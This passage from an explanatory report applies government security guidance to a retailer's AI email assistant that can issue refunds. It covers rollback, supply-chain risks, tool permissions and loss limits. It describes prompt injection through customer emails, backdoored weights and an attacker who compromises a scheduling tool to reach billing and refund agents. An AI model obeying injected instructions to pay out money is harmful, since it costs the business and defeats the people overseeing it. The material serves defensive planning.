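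The last measure is rollback. The agencies recommend preparing an automated return to the last known good version, with a person able to step in. The retailer has to keep the weights together with the matching tokenizer, standing instructions, libraries and settings, since the old weights may behave differently with new instructions. Rollback limits how long a bad update can do harm, but it can't unsend a reply or recover a refund. If every version is suspect, the retailer needs employees who can answer the emails.

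### The tools and the other suppliers

The model is only one of the things the retailer gets from somebody else. Applied to the assistant, the six components in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance look like this:

| Component | What could go wrong | What the retailer can do | What this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Somebody poisoned it, or it was poor to begin with | Prefer builders that describe their data; quarantine and check any data it buys for fine-tuning | The original data, which it can't inspect |
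| Model | The file contains code, or somebody altered the weights | Use a data-only format and keep a register of approved versions | Behaviour that was there when the builder signed it |
| Software | A library is flawed, or a package imitates a real one | Scan packages, list them in a bill of materials and apply patches | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Infrastructure | An intruder moves from the assistant to other systems | Put the assistant on its own part of the network | The connections it needs for its work |
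| Hardware | Drivers or firmware for the graphics processors are flawed | Accept only signed drivers and firmware, and verify them when the machine starts | Flaws in the genuine versions |
| Third-party services | The mail or payment company suffers a breach | Check its security and put duties in the contract | The service's own suppliers |

The retailer has the most influence over the companies in the last row, because it pays them. The Australian centre suggests contracts that let the customer audit the vendor, restrict training on the customer's data, and state who is responsible for what. It warns that dividing responsibility vaguely can leave gaps. For instance, the retailer might assume that the mail company screens messages for injected instructions when it looks only for viruses and spam.

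The centre also recommends comparing several models trained on different data, although it says this may be too expensive for low-risk uses. The retailer could ask a second model, from another builder, whether each refund is justified. The two models are unlikely to have the same backdoor, so a disagreement could expose one. But both may easily obey the same injected instruction, and their agreement could then make an unjustified refund look justified.

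Tools need separate attention because they turn text into actions. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, which is close to the retailer's case, an agent sorts customer support requests and looks up accounts. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only once, at start-up, then relies on the stored answer. An attacker who takes over the scheduling component can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds, all without needing a flaw in the model.

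The agencies recommend keeping a register of trusted components and allowing only approved tools in approved versions. If the retailer added a delivery company's scheduling tool, the engineer would review it, list that version and have the refund service check permission at every request. These measures would have blocked much of the attack in the scenario, but they don't protect the retailer from an approved version that turns out to be malicious, as happened to LiteLLM's customers.

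A tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does, can also influence the model. The agencies say that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so they want plain descriptions in a standard format. They also want each use of a tool logged in a form people can read, and an agent's permissions automatically reduced when it behaves unexpectedly. At the retailer, a third refund to the same customer in a week could suspend the agent's permission to issue refunds until an employee reviews the case, though this rule wouldn't catch a thief who asks for only one refund.

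### The risk that remains

Even if the engineer does all this, the assistant may still follow an instruction hidden in an email or have a backdoor. The retailer can still limit some of the losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that one injected email in twenty succeeds and that the refund service pays up to £20 without approval. A customer who tries for £20 once a day costs the retailer an average of £1 a day. But if somebody posts the wording on a forum and a thousand customers try it on the same day, about fifty will succeed and the retailer will lose about £1,000. A limit of £200 a day on total unapproved refunds would cap the loss at that amount however the model behaves, provided the refund service is secure.

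A limit on refunds does not cap other losses. The model might promise a customer a free replacement, give dangerous advice about fixing a wardrobe to the wall, or insult a bereaved customer. A filter on replies will catch only some of these.

The retailer can accept this risk, narrow the task or decide not to use the model. Accepting it could be reasonable if the company has estimated the likely losses and someone with the authority to accept them signs off on them. But ASD's ACSC and its partners advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying out money in response to strangers' emails does not fit that description.

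A narrower assistant would sort the emails and draft replies, while employees send them and decide on refunds. If the retailer receives a thousand emails a day, and an employee needs four minutes to write a reply but only one to check a draft, the staff would spend about 17 hours a day on email instead of 67. That saves three-quarters of the time that full automation would save. The model could no longer pay anyone or send anything by itself, even if an injection, a planted backdoor or an accident of training made it try. This is a great advantage when nobody can tell which of these flaws the model has. Tired employees would still approve some bad drafts.

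The agencies also tell organisations to consider solutions that need no agent, including getting rid of low-value work. If half the customers are asking when their sofa will arrive, a page showing the delivery date would answer them without a model. The best plan for this retailer is probably such a page and an assistant that only writes drafts. Automatic refunds would save a little more time but bring back most of the risk.

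### Whether small companies can do this

The guidance is written for organisations that employ specialists. The Australian Cyber Security Centre marks its page as content for large organisations, infrastructure and government. The NSA and its partners recommend storing encryption keys in dedicated hardware, hiring outside testers and requiring two people for access to the model weights. A business with only one IT employee can't meet the two-person requirement.

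Some of the most useful measures take little time. One competent person could choose a data-only format, record the hash, fix the library versions, restrict the firewall and limit refunds in perhaps a few days, and leaving out the refund tool takes no time. Watching the alerts, following news of vulnerabilities and repeating every test at each update take more work because they never end. A small company that installed a malicious LiteLLM release on a Friday evening might not have found out until Monday.

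A small company can hand over some of this work by using a hosted model. The NSA's guide is not meant for organisations that use systems deployed by others, because the provider looks after the server and the weights. The company must still decide for itself which tools to connect and what they may do. It also has little chance of negotiating audit rights with a large provider and will usually have to accept the standard terms. *Secure by design* would help such customers most, since they depend on the product's default settings.

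There is little direct evidence of what precautions deploying organisations take. Surveys tend to cover adoption. Cybernews reports that nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies told the consultancy Capgemini that they planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Cost is one reason. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 percent, but the report doesn't say how much of the saving the bank spent on security. The Australian centre cites a survey in which most organisations had suffered data leaks related to AI, but the survey doesn't show which precautions they had taken.

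In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security describes people "moving too fast" and not fully inspecting the models they bring into their systems. He gives no figures, and his company sells security services. Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence because they looked at code rather than opinions, and they found no habit of checking a model's origin. But they examined only public projects that named models a scanner had already flagged, so companies may be more careful in their private code. A survey could settle much of this by asking companies whether they recorded a hash of their model, when they last tested it and who can switch it off.
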